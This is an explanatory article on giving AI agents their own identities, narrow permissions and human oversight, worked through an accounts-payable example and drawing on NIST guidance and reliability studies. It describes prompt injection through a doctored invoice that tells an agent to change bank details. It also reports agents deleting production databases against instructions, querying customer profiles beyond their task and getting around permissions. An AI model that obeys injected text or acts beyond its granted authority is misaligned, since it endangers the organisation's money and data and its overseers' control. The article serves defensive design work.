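# Identity, permissions and human oversight for AI agents in production

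## AI agents, credentials and permissions: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its reader, but it has no further effect until the reader acts on the answer. An agent can send emails, change database records or move money itself. Organisations that use agents therefore have to bring them under access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource. Access control is decades old, and most of its vocabulary applies to agents, but they break one of its working assumptions, that somebody knows in advance what a program will do.

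### The agent loop

Take a company that buys from several hundred suppliers and runs an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads supplier invoices from email, matches each one to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and prepares the payment. A language model alone can do none of this, since all it produces is text. The work gets done because an ordinary program, which engineers often call the harness, surrounds the model and goes round a loop with it:

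1. The harness starts from a goal, here "process today's invoices".
2. It assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive for its next decision: the goal, the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and a record of whatever has happened so far.
3. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model. The tool call is itself only text, with a function's name and its arguments: look up purchase order 4471.
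4. The harness runs the function, usually attaching some proof that the accounting system will accept.
5. The result goes into the context. Say the order was for 40 pumps and the invoice bills for 44.
6. The model makes its next decision with that result in view. It might look up the delivery record, write to the supplier, or set the invoice aside for a person.

The loop may run many times for one invoice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this exchange, in which the agent may fetch tools and data for the model several times.

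The invoice-matching software that many firms already own follows a sequence written by a programmer: read the invoice, find the order, compare the totals, then create a payment if they agree or put the invoice in a queue if they don't. Anyone who can read the code can list every call the program can make and work out which permissions it needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, draws a similar distinction between conventional distributed systems and agents. Developers of conventional systems fix the graph of calls in code and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent works out its sequence of calls while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read.

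So the company has to grant permissions before anyone knows which path the agent will take. Zhou and Zhang add that conditions can change between the time somebody approves an action and the time it takes effect. If the agent queues a payment on Monday and the company withdraws its approval of the supplier on Tuesday, a check that ran only on Monday will let the payment through.

### What the agent can damage

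The accounts-payable agent has five tools.

| Tool | Purpose | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Find invoices and their attachments | The confidentiality of everything else in the mailbox; it also brings strangers' text into the model's context |
| Search purchase orders and delivery records | Match invoices to orders | The secrecy of negotiated prices, if the results end up in the wrong place |
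| Update a supplier's record | Correct addresses and bank details | Every later payment to that supplier |
| Prepare a payment | Draft a payment for finance staff to release | The company's money, if someone releases a duplicate, inflated or misdirected payment |
| Send email | Query a discrepancy with a supplier | Confidential data, and the company's position if the agent agrees to something in writing |

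Access to edit the supplier record is arguably more dangerous than access to the payment tool, because a bad account number diverts every payment to that supplier until someone notices, while a bad draft can cost the company one payment. An agent that matches invoices probably doesn't need to edit bank details at all.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case close to this one. A team in a hurry puts a procurement agent on an existing service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, with broad procurement permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts that the agent awarded without competition, and renewals at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the change automatically. Because the case is hypothetical,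 it doesn't show how often such problems occur, but it illustrates how an agent can cause them without a break-in, using only the permissions on its account.

### Principals, credentials and tokens

A principal is a person, organisation or program that can hold authority in an access system and be kept within that authority. The finance manager and the company are principals, and so is the agent if the company sets it up as one.

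A credential is a secret or signed object, such as a key or token, that a system accepts as proof of identity or authority. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, points out that a static API key, a fixed string that gives access to a service's programming interface, proves rather little. The key does not establish who is calling, because any person or program that gets hold of it can make the same calls.

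Each request goes through two steps that people often confuse, authentication and authorization. Authentication means establishing who or what is making the request. Authorization means deciding whether that requester may perform this operation on this resource. The accounting system might authenticate the accounts-payable agent but deny it access to the payroll.

In a common arrangement, based on the OAuth 2.0 standard, the harness first authenticates to a server that issues access tokens. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that specifies what its holder may do at a given service. The agent's token for the accounting system might last ten minutes and contain the scope "payments.prepare". A scope is a label that names the kinds of operation the token permits. When a tool call reaches the accounting system, the system checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that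 its scope covers the request.

Scopes are coarse. "Payments.prepare", for example, does not specify which supplier the agent may pay or how much. NIST describes a newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, as a response to this limitation. It lets a request for authority specify details such as a single payee and a maximum amount.

Zhou and Zhang use "permission" for one specific allowed operation, and "grant" for the part of a user's authority that the user passes to an agent under stated conditions. An "approval" is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of a wider grant. They also distinguish a tool's availability from authorization to use it. If a tool is in the agent's list, the agent can try to call it, but whether the call should succeed is a separate decision.

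### Connecting agents to tools

The mailbox, the order database and the payment system probably come from three different vendors, and without a shared convention somebody has to write a separate connection to each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common convention for these connections. The operator of the accounting system runs an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools with each tool's description and arguments. The harness fetches the list and adds the descriptions to the model's context. When the model produces a tool call, the harness forwards it to the server, which runs the function and returns the result.

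MCP relies on existing standards for security. According to Booth and colleagues, it mainly uses OAuth to authorize an agent's access, following the draft of version 2.1. Zhou and Zhang describe this as providing endpoint authentication and coarse scopes. The accounting system, or a control in front of it, still has to approve or reject individual payments.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the bank details on file. The model receives that instruction in the same context as the company's own.

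### Four separate questions

Suppose the accounting system holds a draft payment of €48,000 to a pump maker, and an auditor wants to know how it got there. The auditor needs to find out which agent was involved, whom it acts for, what it is allowed to do and who checks it. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

Suppose the company has registered the accounts-payable agent under the agent's own name and key, and the log clearly shows that this agent drafted the payment. The auditor still cannot tell whether the agent was working for head office or for a subsidiary with its own budget, or whether anyone there had the authority to request the payment.

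If the agent signed in with the finance manager's password, the log points to the manager. The auditor knows on whose behalf the payment was made but cannot tell whether the agent or the manager made it, because their actions look identical in the log. NIST reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials, and warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to a transaction they later deny. The manager's name also does not determine what the agent may do, since an invoice-matching agent should not be able to open the payroll just because the manager can.

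An agent can also cause problems while acting within its permissions. *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, describes an agent that reconciles accounts, with read access to transaction ledgers and write access to a table of discrepancies. When it meets an error it cannot resolve, it queries wealthy customers' profiles for comparison. Its identity is valid and every call is technically legitimate. The article says early deployments have shown this behavior but names no company, and the agent could have made these queries only if its account had access to the customer profiles. Part of the problem is therefore excess authority, meaning permissions an agent holds that its current task does not need. Removing those permissions would not prevent every such problem, because an accounts-payable agent that may prepare payments to any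 approved supplier can still prepare one to the wrong approved supplier.

A member of the finance staff looks at the €48,000 draft payment, sees a familiar supplier, a matching order and a plausible amount, and releases it. If the agent changed the supplier's bank details the day before, under a permission that required no one's approval, the payment can still look normal on the screen and the reviewer can miss the change that mattered. Some other forms of supervision would catch it.

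### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST writes technical standards and guidance that organisations well outside the US government also follow. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper consists largely of questions, several of them close to the auditor's:

- On identification, Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.
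- On authorization, they ask how to establish least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task requires, when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at deployment. They also ask how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and what to do when an agent combines pieces of data into something more sensitive than any of them.
- On auditing, they ask how to make agents log their actions and intent in a form that resists tampering, and how to tie each action back to a human authorization.
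- On prompt injection, they ask which controls prevent it and, separately, which ones limit the damage after it has succeeded.

The paper covers agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort, so it covers the accounts-payable agent but not a supplier's agent that writes in to chase an unpaid invoice.

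Galluzzo said the response came to around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed over whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more of them favored extensions. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, also favored extensions and asked NIST to look beyond enterprise uses. NIST has since decided to include consumer-facing agents.

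The August post drew on these comments. Fisher and Galluzzo list five habits that they see organisations falling back into with agents:

- sharing credentials
- relying on long-lived keys
- granting overly broad access
- running agents under a user's local account
- leaning too heavily on human approval

Most of the list would have been familiar to a security team twenty years ago, which is the point of the list. The last item has a newer version involving MCP's elicitation feature, which allows requests for more human input in the middle of a task. It could be used to ask for a password, and the protocol's specification warns against using it for sensitive information. On 15 September NIST (2026) followed up with final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

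The closest thing to a design so far is the set of ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) published on 27 October with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should get involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST intends the tenets to work in combination, and gives the example of the confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its own legitimate authority for a party that lacks it. Stopping one requires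 delegation rules, least privilege and access decisions that do not depend on a model's judgement, all working together.

On 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for incidents caused by an AI system, aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' term "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. A company that counted only control incidents would therefore miss prompt injections, such as a doctored invoice that instructs an accounts-payable agent to make a payment.

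NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI", following an executive order of September 2026. The NCCoE project is at an early stage. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The centre now takes feedback on a rolling basis and has not yet published a draft project description. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, in the programme for a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. The centre will ultimately produce a practice guide with example implementations, which it builds in its laboratory from commercial products. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every one of its ten tenets.

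## The gap between a pilot and a production system

Suppose the company tests its accounts-payable agent before relying on it. Someone in finance exports 50 invoices paid last year, and the agent matches 48 of them to the right orders. This test is clearly a pilot. Six months later, the agent reads the live mailbox every morning, and finance staff release most of its drafts unchanged. The team may still call it a pilot because nobody decided to change its status.

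A security team may approve a credential for a "pilot" that it would have questioned for a live system. Most statistics about agents that "never reach production" also depend on how each source distinguishes a pilot from a production system.

### Telling a pilot from a production system

Six differences are visible without asking anyone what they call the project.

| | Pilot | Production |
|---|---|---|
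| Data | Copies, or invoices the company has already paid | The live mailbox and current supplier records |
| Write access | Results go into a spreadsheet | The agent creates drafts or changes records in the accounting system |
| Cases | Invoices that somebody picked | Whatever arrives, including duplicates, bad scans and disputed bills |
| Running | Sessions with the project team watching | Every working day, including when the project team is on holiday |
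| Owner | Whoever proposed the trial | A named person who answers for the results |
| Outsiders | Nobody outside notices a mistake | A supplier goes unpaid, or a stranger gets the money |

These changes rarely come all at once, so mixed cases need a rule. A reasonable rule is that an agent moves from pilot to production once its mistakes can affect real work, or people outside the trial, before the organisers can discard those mistakes.

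Under this rule, an agent that can only write drafts is in production if someone relies on those drafts for real work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for describing what a financial firm's agents may do, proposes five tiers of autonomy. In the lowest tier, agents only read and suggest, and a person does the operative work. The paper also mentions that the bank DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. If such a draft understates a borrower's debt and the analyst doesn't notice, the bank may lend on the wrong terms, even if the agent cannot write to any system.

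Suppose a team limits a pilot to ten friendly suppliers and two weeks, but gives the agent a production token that works on every supplier record the company has. By the rule above, this agent is in production from the moment its token works. Only its instructions keep it to the ten suppliers, and instructions are a poor barrier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The small scale of the trial limits how much the company learns from it without limiting the damage the agent can do. Separate test and live environments would limit that damage.

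Hsu and colleagues similarly treat the same product as two different risks when it has read-only credentials in a sandbox (an isolated environment where a program cannot affect live systems) and when it has production credentials. They therefore assess a particular deployment, identified by its model version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment and owner. A change to any of these can take an agent outside its limits without anyone deciding that it should. The 48 correct matches out of 50 show how the agent performed as the company had configured it that week. Once someone adds write access and a new model, they are only partial evidence about the running system.

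### Why a good demonstration misleads

An agent that handles 90% of invoices correctly will get through a three-invoice demonstration without a mistake 73% of the time. The audience therefore learns very little from a flawless demonstration, and even less if the presenter picked the invoices. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* argues that companies test many pilots under conditions that are cleaner, narrower and more controlled than the business process the agent will join.

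Long tasks make things worse, because small error rates multiply. Say that processing one invoice takes twenty steps and that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step has no bearing on the next, the chance that all twenty succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

At 200 invoices a day, the agent would make a mistake on about 36. Repeating a task also makes at least one failure more likely. A task that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

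Researchers use two similarly named measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports both for an agent built on GPT-5 that operates a desktop computer. In ten attempts, the agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. Recording ten attempts at each task and showing only the best would therefore produce a successful demonstration for more than three quarters of the tasks.

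The multiplication assumes independence, which often doesn't hold. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a method for testing agents under production-like stress, gives the same warning about its formula for repeated success. In data from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single runs. If the runs were independent, it would succeed three times in a row about 35% of the time, but it did so 61.2% of the time.

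Tasks differ in difficulty, so two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they handle a given task. An agent that averages 90% might succeed 90% of the time on every kind of invoice, and would then get the same invoice right eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Another might always succeed on nine kinds of invoice out of ten and always fail on the tenth, and would then get 90% of invoices right all eight times. The company would much prefer the second agent, since it can identify the tenth kind of invoice and send it to a person. It can only do so if the pilot included invoices of that kind, which is a strong reason to test the agent on unselected cases.

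The steps within one task can't be assumed to be independent either. An agent that looks up the wrong order number may get an error message and try again, and if it can recover this way, the 82% is too low. Errors also tend to cluster. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) observes that a confused agent tends to stay confused, and expects this to make long tasks fail faster than the formula predicts. Clustering alone wouldn't have that effect, because if the average error rate per step stays at 1% and the errors are concentrated in a few runs, more of the other runs have no errors. Long tasks do worse than the formula predicts only if the error rate rises as the run goes on, for instance because early mistakes stay in the context and mislead later decisions.

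Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks, three times per task under each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. They gave partial credit for each part of a task that an agent finished. On software engineering tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for those that take two hours or more. On document processing tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Invoice matching is closer to document processing, so long tasks may be less of a problem for the company than for a software team, although processing files in a test folder is quite different from preparing payments.

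### Measuring reliability

If a pilot's average score hides so much, the company needs other numbers. Rabanser and colleagues borrow four dimensions from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result
- robustness, whether the agent copes with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its actual success
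- safety, how often it breaks constraints and how bad the results are

Consistency of outcomes is measured by running each task five times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. A task that succeeds all five times scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times, because both are perfectly consistent. Four successes score only 0.36, and three score 0.04.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a general assistant benchmark and a simulated customer service desk. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Outcomes remained inconsistent across all models. Most agents handled technical failures such as a broken connection quite well, but many were sensitive to a rewording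 of the request. The most common rule violation at the simulated desk was a wrong charge or refund, which is relevant to anyone planning to use an agent in accounts payable.

Newer models broke fewer rules and gave confidence estimates closer to their real success rates. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.5, which GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken, so the results may understate what current agents can do. The results also don't cover deliberate attacks, such as a doctored invoice.

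Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production. The requirement should be stricter for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

Clarifying the task can also make an agent more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their benchmark's instructions to spell out what counted as success, and the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. By contrast, removing the randomness from how a model picks its words improved two smaller models and made a third worse. Some apparent unreliability comes from ambiguous requests, such as "Process today's invoices", which doesn't specify whether to pay a bill that is €3 over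 the order.

Success also varies with the kind of work, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives estimates for agents that the company's own researchers use. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write the software that runs finished models for users. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

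A company that tried an agent on monitoring and then let it launch things would therefore be surprised by the results. OpenAI also cautioned that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The figures still have an advantage over most benchmarks because they come from work that somebody needed done. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the answers. He also argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts suggest.

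### What the statistics on stalled projects counted

The best-known statistic in this area, that 95% of AI projects fail, comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which says that 95% of organisations get "zero return" on generative AI. Later reports changed the claim. PPC Land described the 95% as organisations with no measurable impact on profit and loss, which is weaker than zero return. Fortune (2025) counted pilot programmes instead of organisations, and defined the successful 5% as those that achieved rapid revenue acceleration. The choice of unit affects the failure rate, because a company with one profitable pilot out of ten counts as a success when organisations are counted, but adds nine failures when pilots are counted.

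Accounts of the sample also differ. Virtualization Review (2025) describes a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, gathered between January and June 2025. Fortune reports 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Either way, the sample consists of people the researchers could reach and projects that companies chose to publicise, so it can't establish a national failure rate. The study also covers generative AI in general, so many of the projects were probably not agents.

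The test for success is demanding. If the accounts-payable agent saved two people an afternoon a week and they spent that time chasing late deliveries, the company might be very happy with it and still see no change in its profits.

MIT NANDA blames a "learning gap", meaning that most of the tools do not retain feedback or adapt to how a company works. That may well be right, but NANDA also develops infrastructure for agents that can learn, as Virtualization Review notes, so the diagnosis favors its own research.

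In McKinsey's 2025 global survey on AI, which had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, 23% said their organisation was scaling an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting with agents. These answers reflect respondents' own beliefs about how far agents had spread, so someone whose company had one dependable agent in one department might reasonably have given either answer. In the same survey, 61% reported that AI had no effect on the operating profit of the whole enterprise, though a single good agent would be unlikely to affect profit at that scale.

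Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Cancellation is a clear criterion, but the forecast period still has a year to run. The poll of 3,412 webinar attendees that Gartner published with the forecast covered how much their organisations had invested in agents, so it can't be used to estimate how many projects will end. Some cancellations would be good news, if the pilot showed that the agent wasn't worth having.

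### How teams run agents in production

Studies of stalled projects provide little information about the agents that reached production. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied some of these agents by asking the engineers who built them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey of people who build agents. They kept the 86 of 306 valid responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

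Pan and colleagues counted a system in their survey as in production if its intended users had it in a live operational environment, and as a pilot if a controlled group of users had it or it ran in a controlled environment. This definition depends on who uses the agent and leaves out what the agent can access. All six pilots in their interviews served real users, so they were probably already production systems by the rule given earlier. Pan and colleagues group pilots and production systems together as "deployed agents", which avoids the problem.

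Of 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their deployed agent could run at most ten steps before it needed user input, and 47% said four or fewer. The arithmetic above helps explain the appeal of short runs. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a four-step run about 96%. Stopping for input helps only if the user notices what went wrong, and the survey question didn't establish that anyone was checking. "User input" could mean an approval or the next question in a conversation.

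The interview findings were similar. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance, and the agent had freedom only within each task. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox. Many agents in production are therefore more like the older invoice-matching software than the word "agent" suggests.

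Teams relied heavily on people to judge the results. Among 31 respondents, who could choose several methods, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with known answers). They compared versions on live users, collected feedback and watched the system run. Evaluation is difficult partly because errors can take time to surface. The team behind the insurance agent learns of some errors only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. An accounts-payable team would have the same problem with a duplicate payment discovered at the end of the quarter.

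About 52% of these agents served the organisation's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Interviewed teams said they started with internal users because errors mattered less there and colleagues could catch them.

The sample has limits, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited through their own networks and Berkeley-connected events, the interviewed teams were mainly in the Americas, and the data are now a year old. Models have improved enough since then that some teams have probably given their agents more autonomy. The study is much better evidence of how careful teams made agents work than of how many teams succeeded.

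### Do missing identity controls keep agents out of production?

In a September 2026 opinion article, TechRadar's *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production*, Ev Kontsevoy argues that agent projects keep stalling because companies cannot identify and restrict agents properly. His case has roughly four steps:

1. Existing access systems recognise two kinds of actor, people and machines. Agents fit neither, because they make unpredictable errors, as people do, and work at machine speed around the clock.
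2. Giving an agent narrow, short-lived privileges in these systems means building a separate integration for every tool. Engineers under pressure to deliver grant broad privileges instead.
3. An agent with broad privileges can do intolerable damage. Kontsevoy mentions one that deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds.
4. Companies recognise the danger and hold their projects back.

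Kontsevoy is chief executive of Teleport, which sells identity and access software, so his company gains if readers accept his argument. Each step is therefore worth checking against independent evidence, and there is some for the first three. The NIST post described in the previous section lists shared credentials and overly broad access among the habits organisations fall back into with agents. The deleted database is a clear example of excess authority.

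If engineers under pressure grant an agent broad privileges, it will probably go live with too much access rather than stall as a pilot. Kontsevoy himself observes that agents already run inside core infrastructure. Hsu and colleagues believe that the lack of a shared way to assess agents slows adoption in finance, yet they also report that the bank BNY has more than 125 live AI use cases on the platform where its employees build agents, and that the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes each week. Weak controls may lead to badly secured production systems at least as often as they keep agents out of production.

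The strongest evidence that something other than permissions holds agents back is a ranking from a survey by Pan and colleagues. Of 29 respondents with deployed agents, 38% put "core technical performance" first among five groups of challenges, 17% put "compliance and user trust" first, and 3% (one person) put "transparency and governance" first. The question asked what mattered most for development and deployment, not what had stopped a project, so the ranking can't establish that reliability is what blocks agents or that permissions hardly matter. None of the five groups mentioned identity or permissions by name. Security was part of "system integration and validation", accountability was part of governance, and privacy was part of compliance, so an engineer who had spent months arguing over credentials had no obvious option to choose. Projects that a security team had stopped would also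 be missing from the results, because these respondents all had deployed agents.

The interviews are more informative than the ranking. In five cases, fitting the agent into older systems with their security and compliance requirements had limited what it could do or where the team could use it. Six teams kept their agents read-only to manage security risks. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the user it worked for, and found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. All these teams had agents running, but access problems had limited the agents' scope. The claim that weak identity and permission controls limit what production agents can do therefore has much better support than the claim that they keep agents out of production.

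Unreliability and weak permission controls both limit what teams let their agents do, and their effects are hard to separate. A team that doesn't trust its agent's judgement will make it read-only, and so will a team that can't restrict write access to the right records. Better permissions would let the second team give its agent more access, but would do little for the first beyond limiting the damage from its agent's mistakes.

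TechTarget offers another explanation, attributing the gap to workflows that nobody has mapped. The pilot shows that the agent can do the task, but the live process then turns out to have unclear owners, weak handoffs and undocumented exceptions. This is plausible, but TechTarget gives no count of failed projects to support it. The explanation also overlaps with the identity argument. TechTarget's checklist for companies covers which systems the agent touches, what data it may use, which steps need approval and who owns the output, and a security team would need the same information before it could set sensible permissions.

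The evidence that poor data is the main obstacle is less direct. Respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey often ranked "data and model integrity" as one of the second-biggest challenges, but that category also includes tracking versions and coping with changes in the task.

The evidence on cost is mixed. The interviewed teams that chose the most capable models found the running costs negligible compared with the salaries of the experts whose time the agents saved. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use in October cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day. Few finance departments would pay that much for invoice matching, but it should also need far less computation than AI research.

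To find out which of these explanations applies to its own agent, the company could give it a separate identity and permission to pay invoices under €500 to suppliers whose bank details haven't changed in a year. If managers still won't switch that on, identity probably wasn't holding them back, and they should look at the error rate or the process around the agent. If they switch it on at once, the missing permission had kept the agent limited to drafting.

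## Identity: telling which agent is acting

Giving the accounts-payable agent a separate identity takes more than choosing a name for it. An agent's identity has three parts:

- a stable identifier that no other agent in the company uses
- evidence that ties this identifier to the program running now
- a record of the agent's owner, purpose and version

Any program can use an agent's name if there is no evidence tying the name to that agent. Without a record of the agent, an auditor may learn that "accounts-payable" drafted the €48,000 payment but not whom to ask about it, or which model and instructions the agent was using at the time.

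Many logs contain something else in place of an agent's identity.

| In the log | What the auditor learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A user account | Someone or something signed in as the finance manager | Whether it was the manager or an agent |
| A shared service account | One of the programs on that account made the call | Which program it was |
| An API key | The caller had a copy of the key | Who the caller was |
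| A model's name | Which model produced the tool call | Which agent made it, since several may use the same model |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model's identity from an agent's, which also depends on the agent's instructions, tools and credentials. The paper cites a survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents, in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent principals and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

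### How a program proves its identity

A workload identity is a verifiable identity for a running program instead of a person. Issuing one raises an awkward problem, because a program that needs a password to collect its first credential must already have a secret. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, avoids this by having the platform vouch for the program. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which would work like this for the accounts-payable agent:

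1. An administrator registers an identifier with the SPIRE server, made up of the company's domain and a path such as "finance/accounts-payable". The entry lists the properties a program must have to receive that identifier, such as the operating-system account it runs under.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On a cloud machine, it can present a document from the cloud provider, which the server checks with the provider. (SPIRE calls this helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)
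3. The harness asks the helper for an identity. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, looks up its properties and compares them with the registered ones.
4. If they match, the helper gives the harness a short-lived certificate signed by the server, together with a private key.
5. The harness and the accounting system exchange certificates when they open an encrypted connection. The accounting system checks the signature and expiry date, and the harness proves that it holds the private key.

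The helper renews the certificate automatically before it expires, so nobody has to store a permanent password in the agent's settings. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs a system built on SPIFFE in production.

The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. It also forbids giving the model access to credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. Encrypted connections often end at a proxy, which hides the original caller from the systems behind it, so the draft also includes ways for an agent to sign individual requests. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had adopted the draft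 by September 2026.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that SPIFFE verifies the infrastructure a program runs on and how the program got there. The accounting system can therefore confirm that a program with the registered properties, on a recognised machine, holds the right key. The check depends on accurate information from the cloud provider and the operating system, so an attacker who controls the machine may be able to obtain the agent's identity.

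The process doesn't establish that the agent is behaving as intended. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating "the container and not the content". If the agent follows instructions in a doctored invoice, none of the properties SPIRE checked have changed, and the certificate remains valid. Hardware that proves exactly which code is running doesn't solve this, because the harness can run the correct code while the model follows the wrong instructions.

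Changes to an agent's configuration can also go undetected. A company can make SPIRE check the fingerprint of the packaged program, which would reveal a change to the harness. But many agents load their instructions from a database and call a model on a vendor's servers, so the instructions and model can change while the package stays the same. Kasselman and colleagues allow for checks of software and configuration whenever a credential is issued or renewed. For example, the company could refuse to renew the agent's certificate if its prompt differed from the approved one. This would catch an unauthorised edit to the prompt, but the agent could still make a bad decision under an approved prompt.

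### Registration, ownership and retirement

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent identity is a life-cycle problem that no credential format can solve alone. Its proposed registration record includes the usual owner, operator and issuer. It also includes the model, who has authority over the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), which memory and data sources the agent uses, whether it may create sub-agents, and when it needs a person's approval.

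The owner should be someone who can answer for the agent's results and have it stopped. However, an agent registered to a clerk who left in March may still be preparing payments in June. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns against tying an agent's management too closely to one user's workflow. The company could assign ownership to a post, such as head of accounts payable, and name the current holder in the record. Ownership would then pass to whoever next takes the post.

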